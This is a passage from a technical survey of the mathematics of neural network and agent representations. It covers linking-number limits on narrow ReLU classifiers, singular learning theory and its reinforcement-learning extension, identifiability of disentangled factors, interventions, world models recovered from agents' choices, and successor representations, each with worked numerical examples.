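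On this account, a network should presumably generalise if it moves the whole surface of each class, including the parts between training examples, to the right side of its decision boundary. Naitzat and colleagues could not test this, since every network they analysed on the artificial data already generalised almost perfectly. Collapsing each class is not enough for generalisation, because Beshkov notes that networks that memorise their training data may also collapse each class. *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) cites earlier studies in which topological features helped to predict how well a network generalises. But generalising to new examples from the same source is a weaker achievement than generalising to data from a new source.

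### Two interlocked rings

Betti numbers describe each class by itself, so they miss how two classes are entangled. Two rings joined like links in a chain have the same Betti numbers as two rings lying side by side. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, therefore use the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. Their main example is a pair of rings in three dimensions:

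first ring: (cos t, sin t, 0)

second ring: (1 + cos s, 0, sin s)

The first ring lies flat around the origin. The second stands upright and crosses the plane of the first at (0, 0, 0), inside the first ring, and at (2, 0, 0), outside it. The second ring therefore passes through the first once, so the linking number is 1. Reversing the direction of travel around one ring makes it −1.

Suppose a ReLU network with three units in every layer has to classify points by ring. Ren and Lim prove that it can never do so perfectly, however many layers it has. The argument goes roughly like this:

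1. The last step of a classifier draws a flat boundary between the classes. If the rings lie on opposite sides of it, each can shrink to a point without touching the other, so their linking number must be 0.
2. A linear step that keeps all three dimensions can rotate, stretch or reflect the rings, but it cannot pull one through the other. At most it changes the sign of the linking number.
3. A linear step that flattens space makes linked rings touch, just as the shadows of two chain links overlap. The network then gives the same output for points from different rings.
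4. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. One can therefore slide every point gradually from its old position to its new one without any point of one ring passing through a point of the other. They might meet at the very end, but then the network again gives them the same output.
5. So either the linking number never reaches 0 or the rings collide, and in both cases the classification is imperfect.

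A network can escape by folding space, which does reverse the order of some numbers. The absolute value is a fold, since it sends −2 to 2 and leaves 1 where it is. Three coordinates are then enough to separate the rings. Take absolute values of x, y and z, subtract 1 from the first, take its absolute value again, and compute the score

S = ||x| − 1| − |y| + |z|

On the first ring, S = 1 − |cos t| − |sin t|, which is at most 0 because |cos t| + |sin t| is always at least 1. On the second ring, S = |cos s| + |sin s|, which is at least 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 therefore separates the two rings.

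Ordinary architectures can build such folds. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets the layer compute an absolute value, since |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). Ren and Lim show that attention, some other activation functions and extra width can also unlink the rings. The obstruction therefore matters mainly for narrow networks, though Ren and Lim also report some evidence from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pairs of classes with stronger estimated linking tended to be harder to tell apart for architectures less able to unlink them.

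The theorem can be used to predict errors that a moving learner would make in places it has avoided. Suppose a robot runs on two interlocked circular rails and uses a network of this narrow kind to tell from its position which rail it is on. If the robot's policy avoids the stretch of the second rail that passes through the first, the recorded positions form a ring and an open arc. An arc can slide out of a ring, so the theorem does not rule out that the network classifies every recorded position correctly. If it does, it must make a mistake somewhere on the avoided stretch, because no such network can classify both complete rings correctly. Predicting this failure under a new policy requires knowing the shape of the rails, since the recorded positions do not show whether the arc closes.

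### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, concerns a network's weights rather than its activity. Each setting of the weights, w, has a loss L(w), its average error on the data. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape, good solutions are at the low points. In a simple statistical model the best solution is at the bottom of a bowl, but in a neural network many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the low points usually form valleys, which can cross.

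For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the right answer is always 0. For an input of 1, its squared error is (ab)², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the solutions form a cross in the plane of a and b. The centre of the cross is a singularity, where the usual statistical approximation of the error surface by a bowl fails.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room there is around a solution. The weight settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. For a bowl with two weights, λ = 1, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. At the centre of the cross, λ = ½, so the volume becomes only about 10 times smaller, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A solution with a low λ counts as simple because the data constrain fewer combinations of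 weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates, so it does not depend on how the weights are written down.

Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

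F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss at the best point in the region, and the logarithm is natural. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows much more slowly, so simplicity matters most when data are scarce.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5, and a complex one has λ = 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one is

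0.01n − 45 log n

With 10,000 examples this is 100 − 414 = −314, so the simple solution is far more probable. With 100,000 it is 1,000 − 518 = 482, so the complex solution is. The two are equally probable at about 48,560 examples. The odds change suddenly around that point, from about 150 to 1 for the simple solution at 48,000 examples to about 55 to 1 for the complex one at 49,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms that could change where the switch happens, but it shows why learning might proceed in jumps even when data arrive steadily.

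The theory also predicts the loss on new data. Watanabe showed that, under suitable conditions, the expected loss on a new example exceeds the loss of the best solution by about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution's expected loss should be 0.0105 (0.01 + 0.0005) above the complex solution's minimum, and the complex solution's should be only 0.005 above it. The complex solution would therefore already generalise better, although Bayesian learning still gives nearly all the probability to the simple one. So a low λ does not guarantee better generalisation. It helps when the solutions fit the data about equally well, which is also when λ decides between them, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. The formula applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

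### Testing the theory in trained networks

Researchers usually have to estimate λ, because exact values are hard to derive even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives new bounds for singular points, where an earlier formula can be far from the known values. To estimate λ, researchers usually start with a trained network and repeatedly change its weights at random, while also moving them towards low loss so that they stay nearby, and record how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that many nearby weight settings also have low loss, so λ is low.

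*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reviews the recent tests. In 2025, researchers found that changes in the estimate marked stages of learning in small transformers. Researchers also used a version of the estimate that varies only some of the weights to distinguish the roles of attention heads, which move information between words, in models whose mechanisms were already known. In 2026, researchers applied such methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the outputs of other models.

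The evidence from these larger models is weaker. According to the same review, researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with and no standard for how far the weights should move. They also had not shown that the estimate adds anything to Fisher information, an older measure of each parameter's importance. The theory has therefore passed its clearest tests in small networks, where researchers could check its results against other evidence.

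### When the data depend on the weights

The analysis so far takes the source of the data as given. L is an average over a distribution of examples, so λ depends on both the weights and the distribution, and a researcher cannot compute it from the stored weights alone. If the network was trained on photographs, the researcher can reuse them. An agent is a harder case because its weights affect which data it receives.

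Suppose an agent repeatedly reaches a fork that leads to a room of brightness 3 on the left and a room of brightness 7 on the right. It has two weights, u and v, which are its predictions for the left and right rooms. If it turns left on a fraction p of its visits, its average squared error is

L = p(u − 3)² + (1 − p)(v − 7)²

If the agent sometimes goes each way, the loss is a bowl with its minimum at u = 3 and v = 7, and the learning coefficient λ is 1. If it always turns left, the loss doesn't depend on v, so λ = ½. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the agent's policy, even when the network and the building stay the same.

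Now suppose the agent turns towards whichever room it expects to be brighter, so that p depends on the weights. With u = 3 and v = 0, it always turns left and always predicts correctly, so its loss is zero. It never discovers that the room on the right is brighter.

Part of the theory still applies after this change. The loss still assigns a number to every setting of the weights, so if the policy varies smoothly enough with the weights, one can still measure volumes and define λ. However, the examples no longer come from a single distribution. An average over old data estimates how well the old policies did, which can differ from how well a new policy would do. Low loss now shows only that the agent has learned about the parts of its environment that it visits.

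Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace loss with regret, G, which is the average return of the best policy minus that of the agent's current policy. If the reward at the fork equals the brightness of the room, the agent that always turns left has a loss of 0 but a regret of 4.

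One can estimate the regret of a new policy from old data by weighting each recorded episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy turned left half of the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, each recorded left turn counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each right turn 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The environment's probabilities cancel because both policies act in the same environment. But the weights multiply over an episode, so an episode of ten left turns would count about 357 times, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

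With this correction, they prove a formula of the same form as Watanabe's:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes, and λ measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights shrinks as their regret is required to be closer to the solution's. The same calculation as before gives the point at which a complex policy with low regret becomes favored over a simple one with high regret.

The proof's conditions show where the environment still matters. The old policies must have some chance of producing every episode the new one could. If the old policies always turned left, reweighting their episodes can't reveal what is in the room on the right. The main theorem also requires that no single episode can have a higher return than the best average return from its starting point. This holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails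 for a slot machine, where a lucky pull returns more than the average. The proof also assumes that episodes are independent. In real training, the results of earlier episodes shape the policy that gathers later ones, so the theorem doesn't cover this part of the feedback loop.

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. Training tended to pass through three stages, with fairly sudden changes between them. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell at each change, while the average estimate of λ over 25 networks rose from 28 to 126 to 329, as the theory predicts.

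In the last stage, λ drifted downwards even though the policy hardly changed. This geometric measurement revealed a change in how the network stored its policy that was not visible in its behaviour, which supports studying the network's internals. But the researchers calculated λ from regret in the grid, so it describes the network together with its environment.

The result may also explain a common failure of generalisation. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. According to the theory, heading for the corner is the simpler policy, and training can favour it until there are enough data. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, neither policy has any regret, so the theory implies that training will favour the simpler one however long it lasts. Earlier experiments in the same kind of grid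 found that agents trained this way go to the corner wherever the cheese is. More data would not help unless the cheese were sometimes elsewhere during training.

All these explanations rely on theorems about Bayesian learning, whereas researchers train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out exactly how the two are related, though their experiment supports the analogy in one small environment.

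### Taking one policy at a time

A defender of the original theories can reply that the theories do not need this extension. If an agent's policy and environment are both fixed, so is the probability of every history. A researcher can therefore hold the policy fixed, record the agent's histories, and analyse them as one would a set of photographs. If the policy changes, the researcher can repeat the analysis.

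This is correct, and it covers many studies of trained networks whose weights no longer change. It also works better across policies than one might expect, because a perfect solution depends on which situations occur but not on how often they occur. At the fork, the best predictions are u = 3 and v = 7, and λ is 1, whether the agent turns left 10% or 90% of the time. Elliott and colleagues similarly compare λ between agents trained with different mixtures of cheese positions, because the optimal policies are the same for every mixture in which the cheese can appear anywhere.

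Imperfect solutions depend more on the agent's behavior. If a network is too small to get both rooms right, the best compromise depends on how often the agent visits each. Learning also changes the policy, and analyzing each policy separately does not explain those changes. Explaining them requires comparing policies, but data from one policy may not help much in understanding another. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026) concludes that when future rewards matter a lot, what a learner gathers under one policy can be "safely generalized" only to similar policies.

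The defender's reply is therefore weakest on generalisation to a new policy. If an agent has always turned left, the analysis correctly shows that v is unconstrained. The agent's prediction when it first turns right then depends on v's initial value and on how the rest of the network has changed v. One could work out that prediction from the weights in advance, but one would have to observe the room to know whether it is right.

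## Proofs about what data and behaviour can reveal

If an agent always turns left, its records look the same whatever the room on the right contains. Statisticians call a feature of the world identifiable if worlds that differ in that feature always produce different data, given enough of it. When a feature is not identifiable, like the contents of that room, no learner can recover it from the data without a further assumption, however large its network or training set. Some proofs of this kind concern what a learner can recover from data with or without actions in them. Others concern what an agent's behaviour reveals about the world in which it acts.

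### Independent factors

Researchers often suppose that a few independent factors generate the data, such as the brightness of a ball and its height in the frame for pictures of a ball. Informally, a representation is usually called disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

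Their proof constructs a second set of factors that explains the images equally well but mixes up the first set. Suppose brightness and height are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The construction then goes like this:

1. Convert each factor to the value that has the same rank on a bell curve (the standard normal distribution). For example, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1.
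2. Rotate the resulting cloud of points by 45 degrees. Two independent bell curves make a perfectly round cloud, so the rotation leaves its distribution unchanged.
3. Convert each new coordinate back to a number between 0 and 1 by reversing the first step.

A ball with brightness 0.5 and height 0.5 keeps the same two numbers. If only its height rises to 0.84, the first step gives (0, 1), the rotation gives about (−0.71, 0.71), and the last step gives (0.24, 0.76), so both new factors change.

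The new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each pair of new values corresponds to exactly one pair of old values, so either pair can describe every picture. Pictures alone therefore give a method no basis for selecting brightness and height over the mixtures, and a representation that is disentangled for one description is entangled for the other. Almost any angle other than 45 degrees would also work, so there are infinitely many alternatives. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the problem remains even with infinite data.

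The theorem requires at least two independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. A more important limit is that the theorem allows factors to produce images in any way, while the real world may be more restricted. In a classic example they mention, Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independent sources can be recovered from their mixtures if the mixing is linear and the sources do not follow bell curves. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that this generally fails when the mixing can be nonlinear. Somebody can therefore make up for what the observations lack by supplying a good assumption about how the world produces them.

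Locatello and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they could not identify the well-disentangled models without using labels. They also did not find that more disentangled representations let a later classifier learn from fewer examples, which weakens the case that disentanglement helps a system generalise.

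The theorem leaves a topological description unaffected only because such a description is too coarse to distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones. The mixing bends the square of possible brightnesses and heights without tearing it, so the square has one piece and no holes before and after. The number of loops can also stay the same. Suppose x and y are independent, evenly spread positions on two circular tracks, each of length 1, and the alternative factors are 2x + y and x + y, ignoring whole laps. These are also independent and evenly spread, and they determine x and y. Either pair of factors gives a torus with two loops. But a single lap in x is two laps in the first new factor and one in the second, so knowing that there are two loops does not reveal which laps are separate in the world.

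### How a world responds to actions

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a definition based on how the world can change instead of on statistical independence. It starts from symmetries, which are transformations that change some properties of the world and leave the others alone. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of an object's position and size, each of which can change without affecting the other. The symmetries must form a mathematical group, which means that one can apply them in sequence and undo each one.

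A representation should reflect these transformations. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) writes the condition as

f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x)

Here x is what the agent observes, g is a transformation of the world, f turns observations into internal states, and ρ(g) is the matching transformation of internal states. Moving the object and then representing it must give the same result as representing it and then applying the internal version of the move. The representation is disentangled if moving the object affects one part of the internal state and resizing it affects another. By this definition, the mixtures of brightness and height are entangled, because raising the ball changes both mixtures. But a learner can use this fact only if it knows what raising the ball does.

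In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) prove that still images do not provide this knowledge. In their example, an agent can be red, green or blue, and an action changes it to the next colour. Repeating the action cycles the agent through red, green and blue in one world, and through red, blue and green in another. Both worlds could produce the same set of unordered images.

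Suppose a network places red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240° on a circle, and represents a press as a turn of 120°. It then predicts that a press changes red to green. This is correct in the first world, but in the second world a press changes red to blue. Recording the colour before and after a single press would show which world the network is in.

With three hues, the network could keep its circle and turn the other way. With four, it might have to rearrange the circle. Suppose it has placed red, yellow, green and blue at intervals of 90°, but the button runs through red, green, yellow and blue. Successive presses then require a turn of 180°, a turn back of 90°, another of 180° and a turn forward of 90°. No single rotation can represent the button, so the still images have not determined the geometry that the network needs. There are six possible cycles for four hues and almost 40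 million for twelve. (The formula in the paper gives at least five alternative worlds for three hues, which is too many, since there are only two ways round. The argument needs only one alternative.)

The theorem has to assume that the representation gives different hues different internal states. A network that gave every hue the same internal state would satisfy the equation in every world, because nothing inside it would ever change. If ρ can be any rule and need not be a rotation, a representation that keeps the hues apart can satisfy the equation wherever the points are, because ρ can be a lookup table from each internal state to the next. In that case the still images leave out only the rule for the action. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used this fact in an experiment where one network learned a representation from still images and a second learned the effects of actions from transitions.

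The proof does not require the learner to act, although the paper's title suggests that it does. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues define "interaction" as training on transitions instead of still images. A recording of someone else pressing the button would distinguish the two worlds just as well, and in their main experiment they generated the transitions before training the network. The proof also does not cover film, because it assumes that the images are unordered. If the button is the only thing that changes the colour, a film shows the cycle even without a record of the presses. If there are two buttons, one for each direction, a film of many hues would show which hues are neighbours but not which button goes which way. Rubin and colleagues' recordings from mice were similarly ambiguous, because they showed the ring of head directions but not which way around it was clockwise.

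In the main experiment, a disc could move left, right, up or down on a square, and when it left one edge it reappeared at the opposite one. Two numbers, x and y, specify the disc's position, but Caselles-Dupré and colleagues show that the internal state needs four if each move is to be a linear operation on it. Repeated moves to the right must eventually bring the disc back to its starting point. If one number represents x, and each move multiplies it by the same factor, this can happen only if the factor is 1 or −1, so the number can distinguish at most two positions. Two numbers can instead represent x as a point on a circle, and y needs another two for the same reason.

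A network trained on still images, with four dimensions available, used only two, which matched x and y. A network trained on transitions, with a learned matrix for each move, learned the two circles. In their ideal versions, the first representation is a flat square with no loops and the second is a torus with two loops. Here the topology of what a network learned depended on whether the training data contained actions.

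However, the representation depended on the researchers' choices as well as on the transitions. They had required the moves to be linear and had given each axis its own pair of dimensions. When they dropped the separate pairs, the network still learned matrices that described the moves, but it mixed up x and y. The benefits were also modest. Classifiers that had to guess the action from two successive states did better with these representations when data or capacity was limited, but with enough of both, they reached perfect accuracy with all the representations. And many actions are not symmetries. An agent cannot undo eating something, for example, and an obstacle on the square would break the symmetry of nearby moves.

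### What interventions add

Causal representation learning aims to recover the hidden factors behind the data and the causal relations among them. Locatello and colleagues connect their theorem to a familiar problem in this field, that infinitely many causal models can produce the same distribution of observations. An intervention, which changes one factor from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone, can rule out some of these models.

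Suppose a robot's software draws a forward speed F and a turning speed T at random from separate bell curves with variance 1. It sets the left wheel's speed to F + T and the right wheel's to F − T. In a recording, each wheel's speed has variance 2, and the two speeds are independent. The recording would be the same if each wheel had its own motor that set its speed independently. If someone then doubles F, the variance of each wheel's speed rises to 5 and the covariance between the two speeds rises to 3, so their correlation is 0.6. With separate motors, doubling the speed of one would have left the wheel speeds uncorrelated. The intervention therefore shows that forward speed and turning speed are the underlying factors.

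This conclusion assumes that the intervention changed only one factor. Coordinated adjustments to two separate motors could produce the same correlation. A learner therefore needs to know something about what the interventions did, though it does not need to carry them out itself.

Interventions can also establish the direction of causation. Suppose air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle have a correlation of 0.8 and jointly follow a bell curve. A model in which pressure moves the needle and a model in which the needle moves pressure can then fit the observations equally well. But they predict different results if someone pushes the needle up by two standard deviations. If the needle moves pressure, pressure should rise by 1.6 standard deviations on average, and if pressure moves the needle, pressure should not change.

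Recorded actions do not always work as interventions. Suppose a caretaker turns up the heating when the forecast is cold, and the records leave out the forecast. The records might show the building getting colder after the heating goes up, and a learner could wrongly conclude that heating cools the building. A learner that chose the setting at random, or whose records included the forecast, would not be misled in this way. Acting for oneself therefore has an advantage, but it comes from knowing how the actions were chosen, which a well-documented experiment by someone else also provides.

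### Working out the world from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, work out what can be learned about an environment from the choices of an agent that already performs well in it. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent always observes the current state and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

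The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The agent must meet this relative standard for every goal up to depth n.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

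√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105. Increasing the depth n to 201 halves it. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the original bound at a depth of 451, so competence over long sequences can make up for a high failure rate. The bound is less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error can be about 0.021, which is twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such an event.

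The proof works by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3, but the observer does not know this probability. The observer gives a robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left first, after which the lamp must light at most k times in ten presses, or step right first, after which the lamp must light more than k times. The first step commits the robot to one side of the bet.

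The chance that the lamp lights at most k times is about 3% for k = 0, 15% for k = 1, 38% for k = 2 and 65% for k = 3. A perfect robot therefore steps right when k is 0, 1 or 2 and left when k is 3 or more. The observer sees the robot switch at k = 3 out of ten presses and estimates the probability as 0.3. A less reliable robot might switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.4, for example, it could step left at k = 2, since the 38% chance of success is more than 0.6 times the 62% chance from stepping right. More presses give a finer estimate. Each press adds two subgoals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, so ten presses and the first step make a goal of depth 21.

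Brooks argued that an agent can consult the world instead of storing a model. The theorem counts against this when an agent must commit itself in advance to a wide range of long goals. The robot, for example, cannot consult the lamp because it must commit itself before the first press. If it could try the button a hundred times beforehand, it could do well without knowing anything about the lamp at the start. The theorem does not apply to a robot with a few fixed habits.

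Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not reveal how likely its actions are to succeed. It only has to know which action is most likely to lead straight to the goal. If two buttons light a lamp equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so an observer cannot put any limits on that probability even if the agent behaves perfectly.

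The experiment tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of data generated by a random policy. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on the least data and 0.034 for those trained on the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. But each agent was built with an explicit world model, which the method could not access. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model the agent already has. It does not test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one, and that claim rests on the theorem.

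### A model with no particular shape

Richens and colleagues recover the model by querying the policy with goals, so they do not establish where in a network it is stored, or in what form. A robot could memorise its first step for each bet about the lamp. For ten presses, its table would list "right" three times and then "left" eight times. The table contains an estimate of the lamp's probability, since an observer can read it off from where the entries change from "right" to "left". But nothing inside the robot varies smoothly with the probability, and nothing has to resemble the layout of the rooms. Another robot could make the same choices by storing the number 0.3 and doing the arithmetic, and the theorem applies equally to both.

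The result still gives some support to people who look for world models inside networks. As Richens and colleagues point out, a network's policy is a function of its activations, so whatever an observer can work out from the policy must be in the activations in some form. Their method also avoids a problem with trained probes, which may themselves learn part of the structure that researchers attribute to the network. In the lamp example, the observer's only information about the lamp comes from the robot's choices. But if an agent has an accurate model and plans badly with it, the method might fail where a probe would succeed.

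The theorem does not settle the dispute between representationalists and interactivists. A representationalist can point out that general competence requires accurate information about the environment. An interactivist can reply that the observer extracted this information entirely from what the agent was ready to do given various goals, which is close to what Bickhard means by representation. Richens and colleagues do not claim to show that the agent uses the model to plan.

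### Hidden states and random choices

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below ½, because an agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

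The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never finds out where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after its first step an agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. No cleverer policy would be more likely to succeed. Only the first step requires knowledge, because it decides which side of the bet the agent is on. Even if the robot could not see the lamp or find the button, it would need to know that the lamp lights on 30% of presses.

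This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states of the world, so that an agent could achieve a goal without detecting that it had. If the goals were instead about the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind those observations. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover from such an agent when its observations are only partly informative, and adds that the result might fail if success counted for less the longer it took. The result for goals about true states is therefore a weak guide to a learner whose only feedback is its own observations.

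Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. In the original proof, a bet about ten presses covers all 1,024 possible sequences of results, while each bet in the new proof covers only two sequences, such as one success and a run of failures. If the lamp lights with a probability of 0.3, a perfect agent would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row, but would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success. Those two choices alone place the probability between about 0.276 and 0.318. An agent's choices can therefore reveal how its environment works even if the agent is not competent at an enormous variety of goals.

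### New goals and new environments

The theorem about general agents concerns new goals in an unchanging environment. Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

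In the barometer example, suppose an agent knows how likely each combination of pressure and needle position is after each of its actions. It can then plan for any goal about pressure, the needle or both, without knowing which affects the other. If someone jams the needle, the old probabilities no longer apply. The agent can work out that the pressure will carry on as before if it knows that pressure moves the needle, but not from the old probabilities alone. An observer who had recovered those probabilities perfectly from the agent's choices could not predict what the agent would do next either.

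## Mathematical models of an agent and its environment as one system

Richens and colleagues' method recovers facts about an environment that hold whatever the agent does, such as how often pressing a button lights a lamp. Many learned representations instead summarise what happens when a particular agent acts in that environment, so they change when its behaviour changes. Several mathematical models treat the agent and its environment as a single system, which lets researchers derive what structure the agent needs to make predictions.

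### How habits change the distances between places

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a learner should generalise between two states according to how similar their successors are, meaning the states that tend to follow them. The successor representation describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. In matrix form it is

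M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

Each row of T lists the probabilities of where the agent will be one step after a given state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later visits lose weight, and the identity matrix I counts the starting state itself. The policy comes in through T, because the chance of moving from state s to state s′ depends on which actions the agent takes:

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

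Suppose a building has three rooms in a row, with an open door between neighbouring rooms. At each step a robot can stay, go left or go right. Robot 1 never uses the right-hand door. In the left or middle room it tosses a coin to decide which of those two rooms to be in next, and in the right room it stays. Robot 2 is its mirror image and never uses the left-hand door. With γ = 0.5, the rows of M give these expected visits to the left, middle and right rooms:

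| Starting room | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Middle | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0.5) |
| Right | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0.5, 1.5) |

For example, if robot 1 starts in the left room, that visit counts as 1. The weights of the later steps (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) add up to 1, and the robot divides these steps equally between the left and middle rooms.

The straight-line distance between the rows for the left and middle rooms is 1.41 for robot 1 and 2.55 for robot 2. Between the rows for the middle and right rooms, it is 2.55 for robot 1 and 1.41 for robot 2. The middle room is therefore closer to the left room for robot 1 and closer to the right room for robot 2, although the building is the same.

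The policy can also change the topology. If one joins every pair of rooms less than 2 apart, each robot's representation has two connected pieces, and the middle room is in a different piece for each robot. For a robot that goes left or right at random, and stays put when it hits an outside wall, the distances are 1.36 between neighbouring rooms and 1.89 between the end rooms, so its representation has only one piece.

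If someone bricks up the right-hand door and the random robot carries on as before, it goes left from the middle room half of the time and bumps into the bricks the other half. In the right room it can only stay. Its T is then identical to robot 1's, so its M is too. One therefore cannot tell from a successor representation whether a wall blocks an agent or the agent habitually doesn't use a door. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) describes the representation as encoding the dynamics that the policy and the environment produce together.

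Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain why an agent might store M anyway. An agent with a full model of its environment can answer almost any question about the future, but only by simulating it step by step. The successor representation stores some of the answers in advance. If r lists the reward in each room, the value of each room under the current policy is simply M times r, so the agent can adapt at once when the rewards move. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting visits one step later, which changes the distances but still puts the middle room closer to a different neighbour for each robot.)

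The stored answers hold only for the policy that produced them. Suppose a reward of 1 appears in the right room. Robot 1's M then gives the right room a value of 2 and the other two rooms a value of 0. In the left room, the robot has no reason to move, because the middle room also has a value of 0. A robot that had stored what each action does could work out that going right twice from there and then staying is worth 0.5. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017) similarly predicts that people should be insensitive to certain changes in a task if they rely on stored predictions about future states.

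*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists dependence on a given policy as one of the representation's two key limits. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) extends the idea across policies, but this requires more than one policy's M. Someone who wants to study representations alone can still say that M is inside the agent, and that its distances correctly predict which rooms the agent will treat alike as long as its policy stays the same. It would be a mistake, however, to read those distances as a map of the building.

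### Predicting the environment, the agent or both

The robots always know which room they are in. When observations leave the state uncertain, an agent has to predict from its history, and what it must remember depends on what it is trying to predict. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make this precise with causal states. A causal state is a set of histories that all give the same predictions about the future, so an ideal predictor has no reason to tell them apart. They define three models, which differ in the future they predict:

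- The environment model predicts observations given actions. Two histories share a state if they give the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions.
- The agent model predicts actions given observations. Two histories share a state if the agent would respond in the same way to every possible sequence of future observations.
- The joint model predicts the actions and observations that this agent and this environment will actually produce together.

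If the agent observes the full state and its policy is fixed, the joint model reduces to the kind of process that T describes, so the successor representation summarizes the joint process.

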